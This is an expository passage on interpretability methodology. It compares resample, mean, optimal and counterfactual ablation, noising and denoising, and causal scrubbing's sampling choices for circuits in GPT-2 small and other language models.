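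Neither position supports a single baseline that is correct for every question. The commenter's view allows a correct baseline for a particular question, but only if that question already specifies the source distribution.

### Is the task distribution a fact about the network?

Once a researcher has fixed the base and source distributions, the result of an ablation is a fact about the network, but the distributions are usually the researcher's choice. For example, Wang and colleagues wrote the IOI templates and chose single-token names, and nothing in GPT-2 small marks these sentences as a group. Li and Janson likewise describe a subtask as a distribution that people curate.

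A small change to the templates can change whether a head appears to matter. Suppose a researcher adds a sixteenth template, "Mary and John left the house and went to the", where a place comes next instead of a name. The imaginary head's signal now varies across the source distribution, so ablating the head affects the output on the original prompts, even though the network is the same as before.

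The size of the effect depends on the mix. Suppose that losing the signal costs the model an amount $c$, that a replacement which carries the signal costs nothing, and that a name comes next in a share $q$ of the source inputs. The average cost of resampling the head on an IOI prompt is then

$$(1 - q)\,c.$$

With the original 15 templates, $q$ is 1 and the head's score is zero. With the extra template, and all 16 equally common, the score is $c/16$. With web text, it is close to $c$. A researcher could give the head any score in between by choosing the mix of inputs.

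The training distribution seems less arbitrary because it shaped the network, and using it would make different studies of the same model easier to compare. However, an ablation that draws from all of the training data removes almost everything specific to the prompt, including its grammar and subject. A circuit that still works under this ablation has to contain much of what the model needs to continue an English sentence, and most of that may not matter to someone studying how the model picks between two names.

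Li and Janson would like researchers to study filtered samples from the training data instead of invented sentences. This would make the tasks more realistic, but researchers would still have to choose the filter. For example, their criteria for which texts count as arithmetic would also determine what varies among the examples.

### Choosing a counterfactual input

Researchers can choose replacement inputs to answer precise questions. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should continue with "Rome". Replacing activations with those from "The Louvre is in" tests which components process the landmark, while using an Italian version of the prompt tests which ones process the language. Researchers can find the components that determine which attribute the model recalls by comparing a prompt that asks for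 the city with one that asks for the country.

Their IOI examples show how fine these distinctions can be. In the Mary and John prompt, the answer is "John", the second name. If the counterfactual input changes only the giver, it reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the apple to". The answer is now "Mary", the first name, so both the answer and its position have changed. If the researcher instead swaps the names everywhere, the prompt becomes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the apple to". The answer is again "Mary", but it is the second name, as in the original prompt. A head that carries only the position of the answer would appear to matter with the first counterfactual input but not with the second.

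Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small changes while exploring, because these help narrow down what each component does. To confirm a hypothesis about a whole circuit, they recommend a wide range of source inputs that together vary everything mentioned in the hypothesis. The researcher then replaces all the activations outside the circuit and checks that the model still shows the behaviour.

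Counterfactual inputs usually keep most of the prompt's tokens in place, which reduces conflicts between the replacement activations and the rest of the run. According to Li and Janson, these conflicts arise because the activation at a position tends to contain information about the token there and its neighbours. A different token at that position can therefore cause a conflict even if the token is irrelevant to the task.

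They support this by comparing IOI with a task called Greater-Than, in which the model continues sentences like "The conflict began in 1889 and ended in 18" with a later year. The loss under resample ablation is relatively low for Greater-Than, where all prompts share one template, so two random prompts differ only in the subject and the years. It is relatively high for IOI, where prompts have many templates, so two random prompts can differ at almost every position. The comparison fits the explanation, but other differences between the tasks could also explain the result. Resampling IOI prompts within a single template, and then across templates, would be a cleaner test.

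*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends matched prompts, preferably made by symmetric token replacement, which swaps key tokens for others without changing the length of the prompt. The paper gives tentative evidence that some other ways of corrupting a prompt make models behave abnormally.

For some tasks, no suitable pair exists. Li and Janson give three examples:

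- To study the effect of a modifier, a researcher might compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it, so the activation for "city" meets the one for "a".
- In directions such as "Make a left turn, then walk forward one block", the order of the steps matters. Reversing them puts a new token at many positions.
- A misspelled word usually breaks into a different number of tokens from the correct spelling, which again shifts the rest of the prompt.

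A researcher can sometimes get a matched pair by changing the question. "Paris is also a city in the country of" has the same length as the version with "not", but using it means comparing two modifiers instead of comparing a modifier with none. Matched pairs are even harder to construct when studying which components support a broad ability, such as writing grammatically, because there is no short list of tokens to swap.

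Researchers can also agree on a shared set of counterfactual inputs instead of each choosing their own. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables in language models. MIB supplies a fixed counterfactual for every input, so all entries are tested the same way. This makes their scores comparable, but the counterfactuals may not be the right ones for other research questions.

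### Patching in the other direction

A researcher can also reverse resample ablation, running the model on the other input and inserting an activation from the normal prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call the normal prompt clean and the other one corrupted. If $x$ is clean and $x'$ is corrupted, the two procedures are

$$\text{noising: } M_A(x, A(x')), \qquad \text{denoising: } M_A(x', A(x)).$$

Noising tests whether the component's original activation is necessary for the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour.

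Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ both output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If the next step requires both to be 1, noising $A$ breaks the behaviour, but denoising $A$ doesn't restore it because $B$ is still 0. If the next step requires only one of them to be 1, noising $A$ has no effect because $B$ is still 1, but denoising $A$ restores the behaviour completely.

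Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to this second arrangement. GPT-2 small's Name Mover Heads look less important under noising because other heads make up for their loss. Under denoising, the model would run on a prompt with three unrelated names and receive head 9.9's activation from the Mary and John prompt. No other head would promote "John", so head 9.9's contribution should be easier to see.

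But denoising can hide the earlier parts of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer activates on the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean activation includes the result of everything before it.

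Noising is usually very sensitive, since many components can break a behaviour, while denoising usually isn't, since few components can restore it alone. A narrow set of prompts, where the clean and corrupted versions differ only slightly, makes noising less sensitive. It also makes denoising more sensitive, because there is less to restore and a single component is more likely to be enough.

If both inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, noising and denoising both run the network on one random input with an activation from another. Noising compares the output with the answer for the input the network ran on, and denoising compares it with the answer for the input that supplied the activation. A researcher who saves the outputs can therefore do both with the same runs. This doesn't work if the corrupted prompts come from a different distribution, as Wang and colleagues'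 three-name prompts do.

The direction also matters for testing whole circuits. One test inserts the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run, and another inserts corrupted activations everywhere outside the circuit in a clean run. The second test is stricter because it corrupts all the connections outside the circuit, so clean information has to pass through the circuit to reach the output. Miller and colleagues point out that in the first test, the clean activations can still reach the output through those outside connections.

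*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tested only inserting clean activations into corrupted runs and left the opposite direction to future work, so its advice on corrupted prompts may not apply to resample ablation.

### How circuits shift with the counterfactual

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the choice of counterfactual affects the circuits that an automatic search finds. Their main method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing the signal on each connection, then selects a circuit from the highest-scoring connections. They applied it to GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models on IOI, Greater-Than and a subject-verb agreement task.

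They used two main measures. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit gives a different answer from the full model. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits with sets of connections $E_1$ and $E_2$:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no connection in common.

In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues made counterfactuals for GPT-2 small by adding random noise to the prompt's token embeddings, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits they found changed with the strength of the noise, and the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a strength of about 0.2. They conclude that stronger noise tests which components respond to large changes in the input instead of small ones. This is reasonable, but noisy embeddings don't correspond to any real text, so the experiment is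 only indirect evidence about how to choose between real source inputs.

Another experiment compared activations from a corrupted prompt with two kinds of average, one computed separately for each position. The table shows the results for two cases, with the rest of the search unchanged.

| Model and task | Replacement | Circuit error | Connections | Overlap with the circuit from the plain average |
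|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Corrupted prompt | 0.11 | 20 | 1.00 |
| | Plain average | 0.12 | 20 | 1.00 |
| | Average for each position | 0.14 | 21 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Greater-Than | Corrupted prompt | 0.20 | 16 | 0.57 |
| | Plain average | 0.19 | 28 | 1.00 |
| | Average for each position | 0.41 | 33 | 0.30 |

In GPT-2 small, the corrupted prompt and the plain average led to the same circuit. In the Llama model, the corrupted prompt led to a circuit of 16 connections and the plain average to one of 28. Their overlap of 0.57 is possible only if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. One would expect this if the plain average removes more information than the corrupted prompt does, so that the circuit needs 12 more connections to supply that information. The average for each position doesn't fit this pattern, since only 14 of the 33 connections in its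 circuit also appear in the circuit from the plain average.

These shifts are hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits vary when the kind of counterfactual stays the same. Méloux and colleagues measured this by repeating the search on random resamples of the same data. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.33 for the Llama model on Greater-Than and 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI. Switching from a corrupted prompt to the plain average therefore changed the circuits less than resampling the data did.

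Some of the circuits also matched the full model too poorly to be very informative. For the same Llama model on IOI, the three kinds of replacement gave circuits of six or seven connections that disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that small samples and approximations in the search may cause part of the instability. They recommend varying the counterfactual and reporting how the circuit changes.

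A different circuit also needn't mean a different mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed only how common the tokens were. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to continue with "D". They divided the tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a control condition, and ran three searches per condition in each of five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

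The 75 circuits looked specialized for common or rare tokens, but connections found with one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations had confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests also detected this difference.

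Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence that a new source distribution has exposed a new mechanism. But Makou and colleagues didn't change which facts the ablation removes. When two ablations remove different facts, as zero and resample ablation do in Miller and colleagues' compiled network, no amount of extra data would make the two circuits match.

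## Should several components be resampled from one input or from different inputs?

Even after choosing the source distribution, a researcher who resamples several components at once can take the replacement activations from one input or from different inputs. Suppose the researcher ablates Name Mover Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together on the Mary and John prompt. If all three replacement activations come from the prompt about Charlie and David, the heads will probably all promote "David". If each comes from a different prompt, the heads may promote three different names. The two methods give each head the same distribution of replacements and differ only in how the replacements for different heads are related.

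Redwood Research discusses a case with four components. In the notation used here, $C_1$ and $C_2$ feed into a calculation $V$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ feed into another calculation $W$, and the hypothesis is that none of the four matters. The researcher has three options.

| Source inputs | Distribution of the replacements | What the network may still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| One for all four components | $P(C_1, C_2, C_3, C_4)$ | Any relation among the four |
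| One for $V$ and one for $W$ | $P(C_1, C_2)\,P(C_3, C_4)$ | The relation between $C_1$ and $C_2$, and the one between $C_3$ and $C_4$ |
| One for each component | $P(C_1)\,P(C_2)\,P(C_3)\,P(C_4)$ | Only the distribution of each component on its own |

All three options cut the connection to the base input, but they test different claims. Suppose $C_1$ and $C_2$ are always equal, both +1 or both −1, and $V$ multiplies them. The product is always 1 in the intact network. It is still 1 if both activations come from one source input, whichever input that is. If they come from different source inputs, the product is −1 in half of the runs, so the network depends on the two activations coming from the same input.

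Redwood Research considers all three options reasonable, but notes that separate draws test a more specific hypothesis because they permit strictly more swaps. Separate source inputs can produce every combination that a shared input can, plus combinations that no single input produces, such as +1 and −1, so the hypothesis can fail in more ways.

### Why causal scrubbing shares some draws

Causal scrubbing uses the middle option by default. For each important calculation, the algorithm draws one source input and uses it for all the unimportant components that feed directly into that calculation. In the bracket network, for example, one random sequence supplies everything the final calculation receives from outside the three important heads.

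Redwood Research gives two reasons for not separating every component. One is that the result would depend on how the researcher draws the network's graph. Suppose an unimportant component outputs +2 or −2 with equal probability, and $V$ adds this number to its other inputs. The researcher can redraw the component as two nodes that each output half of the number, without changing the function the network computes. $V$ then adds either +1 and +1 or −1 and −1.

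The resampled component gives $V$ either +2 or −2 when it is drawn as one node. If it is drawn as two nodes with separate source inputs, the total is 0 in half of the runs, which never happens in the intact network. With $k$ equal pieces, each with its own source input, the variance of the total is $4/k$, so the total approaches the component's average as $k$ grows. A researcher could therefore turn resample ablation into mean ablation just by redrawing the graph.

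Using the same source input for all the pieces prevents this, because they always add up to an activation that the component actually produces. Similarly, resampling all 64 channels of head 9.9 from one prompt gives the same result as resampling the whole head, but resampling each channel from a different prompt does not.

The other reason is that researchers don't usually mean to claim that every correlation is irrelevant. Redwood Research wants the inputs to each calculation to stay "somewhat reasonable", with some of the correlations they have in the training data, but isn't sure which correlations matter. If every component had its own source input, researchers would immediately have to add claims about which components belong together to keep the loss from becoming very high. This is a practical argument for resampling some components from the same input, but it doesn't show that correlations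 between the parents of one calculation matter more than others, since the outputs of $V$ and $W$ may also be combined later in the network.

The result under the default also depends on how the researcher draws the computation graph. Suppose two unimportant components feed into one important calculation, and the researcher redraws that calculation as two important ones that each take one of the components. The default then switches from one shared input to separately sampled inputs. Redwood Research deliberately lets researchers duplicate a node to sample its parts separately, or combine nodes to sample them together.

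### Which correlations scrubbing keeps

According to Lemma 1 in Redwood Research's appendix, the values that enter each step of the explanation have the same joint distribution under scrubbing as when the explanation runs on ordinary inputs from the dataset.

The proof relies on how the algorithm picks replacements. Suppose a step of the explanation has the value "true" on 30% of the dataset. The algorithm starts from a random input, so the replacement must be a "true" input 30% of the time, and each "true" input is equally likely to be picked. Each input is therefore as likely to be the replacement as it was to be the starting input, and the same argument applies at the next step.

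Theorem 2 shows that, among all the ways of choosing source inputs that satisfy Lemma 1, scrubbing uses the one with the highest entropy (a measure of unpredictability). Scrubbing keeps the correlations that the explanation requires and adds no others.

For example, suppose a dataset consists of pairs of equal numbers from 0 to 7, such as (5, 5), all equally common. According to the explanation, $A$ computes whether the first number exceeds 3, $B$ computes whether the second does, and $D$ combines the results. Scrubbing can give $A$ a 4 and $B$ a 7, but it can't give them a 4 and a 2, because in the data either both numbers exceed 3 or neither does. A real pair has 3 bits of entropy, since one number determines the other. A scrubbed pair has 5 bits, one for whether both numbers exceed 3 and two more for each number's exact value. Drawing the two numbers independently would give 6 bits.

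Both results take the graph as given. Lemma 1 guarantees only that correlations between values in the explanation are preserved. Correlations between activations that the explanation leaves out survive only where components share a source input, as the unimportant parents of one calculation do. The theorem determines a single distribution once the researcher has drawn the graph and stated the hypothesis, but it gives no reason to prefer one graph over another.

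### When separate draws make the network look better

Resampling components from different inputs can improve performance by breaking a correlation between them. Suppose $C_1$ and $C_2$ are always equal, and are +1 or −1 with equal probability. They add only noise to the output, and the harm they do is the square of their sum. In the intact network the sum is +2 or −2, so the harm is always 4, and it stays at 4 if both are resampled from the same input. If they are resampled from separate inputs, the sum is 0 in half of the runs, so the average harm falls to 2. The resampled network then performs better than the intact one, although nothing about the noise has been explained.

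For components with an average of zero, the general formula is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C_1 + C_2)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(C_1) + \operatorname{Var}(C_2) + 2\operatorname{Cov}(C_1, C_2).$$

Separate draws remove the last term, which is 2 in this example. Redwood Research warns that sampling correlated terms independently reduces the variance of their sum, but this is true only if the terms are positively correlated. If $C_2$ is always the opposite of $C_1$, the real harm is 0 and separate draws raise it to 2. Separate draws can therefore make a network look better or worse than it is, depending on the sign of the correlation.

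Noise of this kind can arise when a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that the features interfere with one another. Underestimating the noise lets other mistakes go unnoticed. Suppose an explanation breaks the correlation between $C_1$ and $C_2$, which lowers the harm from the noise by 2, and also leaves out a useful component whose removal raises the loss by 2. The two errors cancel, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss.

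### The bracket network

Redwood Research found a real example in its bracket network. Head 2.1, which checks the order of the brackets, reads an activation at every position in the sequence. When the researchers took the head's whole input from a single sequence that agreed with the original on this check, the explanation recovered 93% of the loss. They then made the more specific claim that each position carries only whether the check passes there. This allowed them to draw a separate sequence for each position, and the score fell to 77%. (Refining the check later raised it to the 84% reported for the first and third claims.)

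The activation at each position is a sum of outputs from earlier layers, so the researchers could split it further. Taking the terms at each position from two sequences raised the score from 77% to 81%, and taking them from four raised it to 84%. The researchers had expected a lower score, because the split made the hypothesis more specific again.

Separate draws across positions and within a position had opposite effects because the network combines the activations differently in the two cases. A sequence can pass the check at one position and fail it elsewhere, and its activation at the position where it passes may carry traces of the failure. Head 2.1 responds to a failure at any position, so one trace can be enough to make the network answer "unbalanced". If 2% of activations carried a trace, 40 independent draws would include at least one trace in 55% of runs. Within a position, the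 network adds the terms together, so mixing terms from several sequences dilutes the trace.

The researchers don't accept the higher scores as evidence for the more specific claims. If the terms at a position can come from different sequences, they can also come from the same one, and sampling them that way gives 77% again. This is a convincing reason to distrust the improvement, and it shows that a more specific hypothesis isn't always tested more strictly.

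The full explanation mixes activations from up to 51 sequences: 42 for the positions that head 2.1 reads, four each for heads 1.0 and 2.0, and one for everything else. In the experiments that didn't split head 2.1's input, it made little difference whether unimportant components shared a source. Where it does make a difference, a fair comparison of two explanations has to use the same sampling rule for both. Otherwise, their scores could differ because of which components share a source input rather than because one explanation is better.

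### Resampling by position and by connection

The same question arises for token positions in language models. Suppose a researcher resamples a whole layer on the Mary and John prompt. If the activations at all 14 positions come from one other IOI prompt, they still reflect a sentence in which one name appears twice. If each position's activations come from a different prompt, the names will usually all be different. Resampling each position separately therefore also tests whether the model depends on the repetition, which is central to how it solves the task.

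Ablating connections instead of components can make the network run as if one component had two activations at once. If $B$ feeds into both $C$ and $D$, and $C$ also feeds into $D$, then resampling $B$ as a component changes what both receive. If only the connection from $B$ to $C$ is resampled, $D$ still receives $B$'s original activation, along with an output from $C$ that depends on the replacement.

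Causal scrubbing takes this further by giving each path through the graph its own copy of the components along it. $D$ can then receive $B$'s activation from one source input directly and from another through $C$. A researcher can therefore claim that $B$ matters to $D$ but not to $C$, but the separate copies also create more mixed states.

Many tests of circuits avoid most of these choices by using a single source input. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) replaces the output of every component outside the circuit with that component's output on the same corrupted input, then measures how far the circuit's predictions diverge from the full model's. Researchers who use a single source input still have to decide what to replace. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score changes when they ablate connections instead of components, and when they treat a component at different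 token positions as separate parts of the circuit.

### Letting an adversary choose

Neither shared nor separate draws are always the harder test, so Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary choose between them. The adversary adds claims to the original hypothesis, and the combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the added claims permit it. If the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the noise example, the adversary would show that the correlation between $C_1$ and $C_2$ matters by requiring a shared source input, which would raise the harm from 2 to 4. If the two components always cancelled, the same requirement would show this by lowering the harm from 2 to 0.

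The proposal also covers mistakes unrelated to sharing a source. Redwood Research describes a model that has to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. Easy and hard rounds are equally common, and the model may answer "I don't know" for 0 points. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong guess loses 1, so guessing earns 0.5 on average. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong guess loses 20, so the model answers "I don't know". It averages 0.25 points over all rounds.

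Under a false explanation, the model gives the right answer in hard rounds. Scrubbing then treats a hard round whose right answer is 1 as equivalent to an easy round in which the model guesses 1. Half of the hard rounds receive an output from such an easy round, and that output is always right. The average in hard rounds rises from 0 to 5, and the overall average rises to about 2.6. An adversary could add that the type of round matters. Scrubbing could then swap outputs only between rounds of the same type, and the overall average would return to 0.25.

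The main obstacle is again the freedom to redraw the graph, because the adversary may draw the network in a way that doesn't fit the original hypothesis. Redwood Research has no general method for combining the two, and considers this a serious problem because redrawing is so useful in practice. It also suspects that no efficient test can reject every false explanation, so an explanation that survives one adversary could still fail against a better one.

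A stronger adversary could choose the exact replacements. In the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris thinks searching for the most damaging set of permitted swaps is equivalent to letting an adversary add claims. Another commenter points out that an adversary could also find the single most damaging replacement and use it every time. If one source input in a thousand makes the network fail, random draws will cause a failure in 0.1% of runs, while this adversary will cause one in every run.

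An adversary can also choose which components to ablate. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a network's weights into pieces and requires the output to stay the same when researchers remove any combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces. Removing all of them at once is a weaker test, because two pieces may cancel each other's effect on the output. Removing only one of them would then change the output, so the stricter test counts both as important, while removing both would change nothing.

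Shared resampling also misses two components that always cancel, because their activations still cancel when both come from one source input. A researcher can leave out both components if the goal is only to find which ones are enough to reproduce the output, but not if the goal is to learn what each component does, because each one offsets the other.

Testing every combination is impossible in all but very small networks. The 118 heads outside the IOI circuit alone have about $3 \times 10^{35}$ subsets. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore uses gradient ascent to search for damaging combinations. It tests a decomposition of a language model with 67 million parameters by measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the decomposition's predictions and the original model's. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so the decomposition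 is somewhat robust to a short search but not at all to a long one. The researchers add that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable, which leaves the length of the search for whoever runs the test to choose.

Applying this search to resample ablation would create two further problems. First, gradient ascent uses partial ablations, but a blend of the original activation and a resampled one may be a value that the component never takes. Second, if the search picks the most damaging source input separately for each base input, the replacement depends on the base input, so the ablation is no longer total. On IOI prompts, for example, the search could always pick a source whose answer is the wrong name in the base prompt. In their test, the researchers used the same setting for each piece across a batch of 128 sequences, which stops the search from exploiting the quirks of a single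 input. To keep resample ablation total, the search would similarly have to choose source inputs without using the base input.

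## Does resampling measure lost information or misleading information?

Li and Janson think resample ablation overstates how much a network needs a component, so they propose searching for the replacement activation that does the least damage. A resampled activation removes the component's information about the base input, but it also adds information about another input, which later layers process as if it were about the base input. Some of the damage may therefore come from misleading information rather than missing information.

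### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. When a researcher resamples head 9.9 on the Mary and John prompt, deletion is the loss of the head's push towards "John". If the source input is the prompt about Charlie and David, spoofing is the new push towards "David".

Spoofing can make the network treat one input as another. If every head that copies the answer takes its activation from the Charlie and David prompt, the model will probably predict "David", as it would on that prompt. Spoofing can also create a conflict between heads. If the researcher resamples only head 9.9, that head promotes "David" while heads 9.6 and 10.0 still promote "John".

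The conflict is the familiar problem of mixed states. Spoofing, where the model treats one input as another, is a separate problem that can occur even in a natural state. For example, replacing the whole residual stream after layer 8 with the one from another prompt gives the later layers a state that the network produces in normal use, and the model then answers that other prompt. Realistic activations therefore don't prevent spoofing. They may even make it worse, because an ordinary activation from another prompt can clearly signal a specific wrong name.

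Li and Janson object only to replacements that put misleading information into later calculations. They don't require the resulting state to be natural, because nearly any replacement breaks the close relations between components.

A simple example shows how deletion differs from spoofing. A classifier relies on one component to tell apart two equally common inputs, and it gives the right label a probability of 99%. (The original example uses 100%, which makes the loss from a wrong answer infinite.) Without the component's information, a sensible output would be 50% for each label, and its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output would be 0.64. Resampling never produces this output. Half of the draws match the base input and give zero divergence, and the other half make the classifier 99% sure of the wrong label, which gives a divergence of 4.50. The average is 2.25, about three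 and a half times the divergence of the 50% output.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson want to know the best performance the network could have achieved without the component. If two total ablations remove all the information the component carries about the base input, but one hurts performance more, the lost information can't explain the difference. They therefore look for the total ablation that hurts performance least.

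Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component has the same value $a$ on every input:

$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big).$$

Optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant $a^*$ that minimizes $g$. The loss compares the ablated network's predictions with the intact network's, so $g(a^*)$ is also the ablation loss gap, $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$.

No total ablation can have a smaller gap. To prove this, suppose the replacement $\tilde{A}$ is random but independent of the base input $X$.

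1. Consider only the runs in which $\tilde{A}$ has some particular value $a$. Because $\tilde{A}$ is independent of $X$, the base inputs in these runs have their usual distribution, so the average loss is $g(a)$.
2. By the definition of $a^*$, $g(a)$ is at least $g(a^*)$.
3. Averaging over all values of $\tilde{A}$ gives

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[g(\tilde{A})\big] \ge g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

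Resample ablation averages $g$ over the component's ordinary activations, while optimal ablation takes the minimum of $g$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum. The proof also covers several components at once if $a$ stands for a list of values. The resampled activations can then come from one source input or from several, since both choices are independent of the base input. But the proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the base input, so step 1 fails.

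Li and Janson conclude that the excess, $\Delta_{\text{resample}} - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$, is "entirely caused by spoofing". Both ablations delete all of the component's information about the base input, so the extra damage from resampling must come from what it inserts.

The size of the excess depends on the network. In the linear network with squared loss, the best constant is the mean, and the resample gap is twice the mean gap, so half of the resample gap is excess. In the squaring example, where the component outputs +1 or −1 and the next step squares it, +1 and −1 are both optimal constants. The optimal and resample gaps are both 0, so there is no excess.

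The optimal gap can also include spoofing, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because there may be no constant that gives the network an uncertain output. Suppose the later layers of the two-input classifier respond only to the sign of the activation. Any constant then makes the classifier assign 99% probability to the same label for both inputs. That label is right for one input and wrong for the other, so the average loss is 2.25, the same as under resampling.

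Components that cancel also remain a problem. If $A$ and $B$ always agree and the next step computes $A - B$, the two components together contribute nothing to the intact network. Yet replacing $A$ with the best constant, 0, gives a squared error of 1, compared with 2 under resampling.

### The excess on single components

There's no formula for $a^*$ in a real network. Li and Janson start from the component's average activation and improve it by gradient descent, which gives a good constant but not necessarily the best one. They measured the gap for all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, training a separate constant for each token position except the late positions, which share a single constant.

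| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, then, more than four fifths of the resample gap is excess. The average optimal gap is only about 6% of the average resample gap, which suggests that the excess is especially large for the components that score highest under resampling.

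The rank correlations measure how similarly two methods order the components by importance. Resampling agrees with counterfactual ablation about as well as mean ablation does, even though its gaps are much larger. Spoofing therefore seems to inflate the scores more than it changes the ranking.

Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as their benchmark because they consider it the best earlier measure of deletion. But counterfactual ablation still inserts other names and keeps the rest of the prompt the same, so a high correlation with it doesn't prove that optimal ablation measures deletion correctly.

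In their conference slides, they add that counterfactual ablation removes less information than optimal ablation yet causes a higher loss, which they take as evidence that most of the loss comes from spoofing. This argument has a weakness on the IOI task, where the slides show a counterfactual prompt with three different names. The activations from that prompt indicate that no name repeats. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a constant fitted to IOI prompts can preserve the information that a name repeats. Counterfactual ablation therefore removes less information about the particular prompt but can remove information about the task that the constant keeps.

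### Circuits with optimal constants

Li and Janson also used each kind of replacement to search for circuits. Their search gives every connection in the network a probability of belonging to the circuit. At each step, it keeps some connections, ablates others, and blends the original and replacement activations on a random few. The effect of changing a connection's blend indicates whether that connection is worth keeping, and the search adjusts its probability accordingly. When the search uses optimal ablation, it trains the replacement constants at the same time.

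The graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. For circuits with 1,000 connections on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, using optimal constants outside the circuit gave a loss 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation. The task therefore needs far fewer connections if the rest of the network is set to well-chosen constants.

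They also compared these circuits with ones that researchers had worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size as the manual one had a loss only 29% lower. Under each of the other methods, a circuit with fewer connections than the manual one had a loss 84% to 85% lower. The pattern was similar on the Greater-Than task. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important parts, so the other methods must be raising their loss through spoofing. That's plausible, but optimal ablation's constants might also make up for parts that the manual circuits wrongly leave out.

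Training the constants might teach the network the task, so that almost any circuit would pass. To check this, Li and Janson compared the circuits from their search with random ones of similar size. To save time, they trained the constants on 200 batches instead of the usual 10,000.

| Replacement | IOI, searched | IOI, random | Greater-Than, searched | Greater-Than, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
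| Mean | 0.264 | 4.529 | 0.033 | 1.010 |
| Resample | 1.779 | 6.527 | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| Optimal | 0.176 | 2.723 | 0.029 | 0.900 |
| Counterfactual | 0.191 | 4.264 | 0.021 | 1.785 |

Random circuits still performed badly with optimal constants, so the constants can't produce the behaviour by themselves. This test is less informative about circuits selected by a search. Drori's circuit for a nonsense rule shows that a search can find unusual combinations that work, and a random sample would miss them.

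With the searched circuits, resampling gives about ten times the optimal loss on IOI but only about twice on Greater-Than. Some of the excess loss on IOI may therefore come from mixing sentence templates, which doesn't happen on Greater-Than. If so, a source distribution with better-matched prompts would reduce it.

### What a network can do without and what it uses

The proof shows which total ablation has the smallest gap. Whether that gap is the right measure depends on what the researcher wants to know.

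Li and Janson ask how well the network could do without the component. A defender of resampling can instead ask whether the network's behaviour depends on which input the activation came from. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing method tests claims about this dependence. If a swap that the explanation permits misleads the network, the network was responding to information that is irrelevant according to the explanation, so spoofing is part of the evidence against the explanation.

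Suppose $A$ and $B$ always agree, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the next step outputs the sign of $A + B$. If $A is fixed at 0, the sum equals $B$, so the output is always right and the optimal gap is 0. If $A$ is resampled, it disagrees with $B$ in half of the runs, and in those runs the sum is 0 and the network gives no answer. Optimal ablation shows that the network can do without $A$, even though resampling shows that it uses $A$ in every ordinary run.

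The same is true of $B$, so optimal ablation gives both components a score of 0. But when both are fixed at constants, the output is the same for every input and wrong half of the time. A component can therefore score 0 because it has a backup, even if the task requires the information it carries. Redwood Research's dropout example has the same structure. Optimal ablation would give M2 the low score that Redwood Research considers a mistake.

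Li and Janson concede that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the network didn't previously use for a task. They think this is unlikely to matter much when the task is complex, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. But GPT-2 small has backup heads for the task they study.

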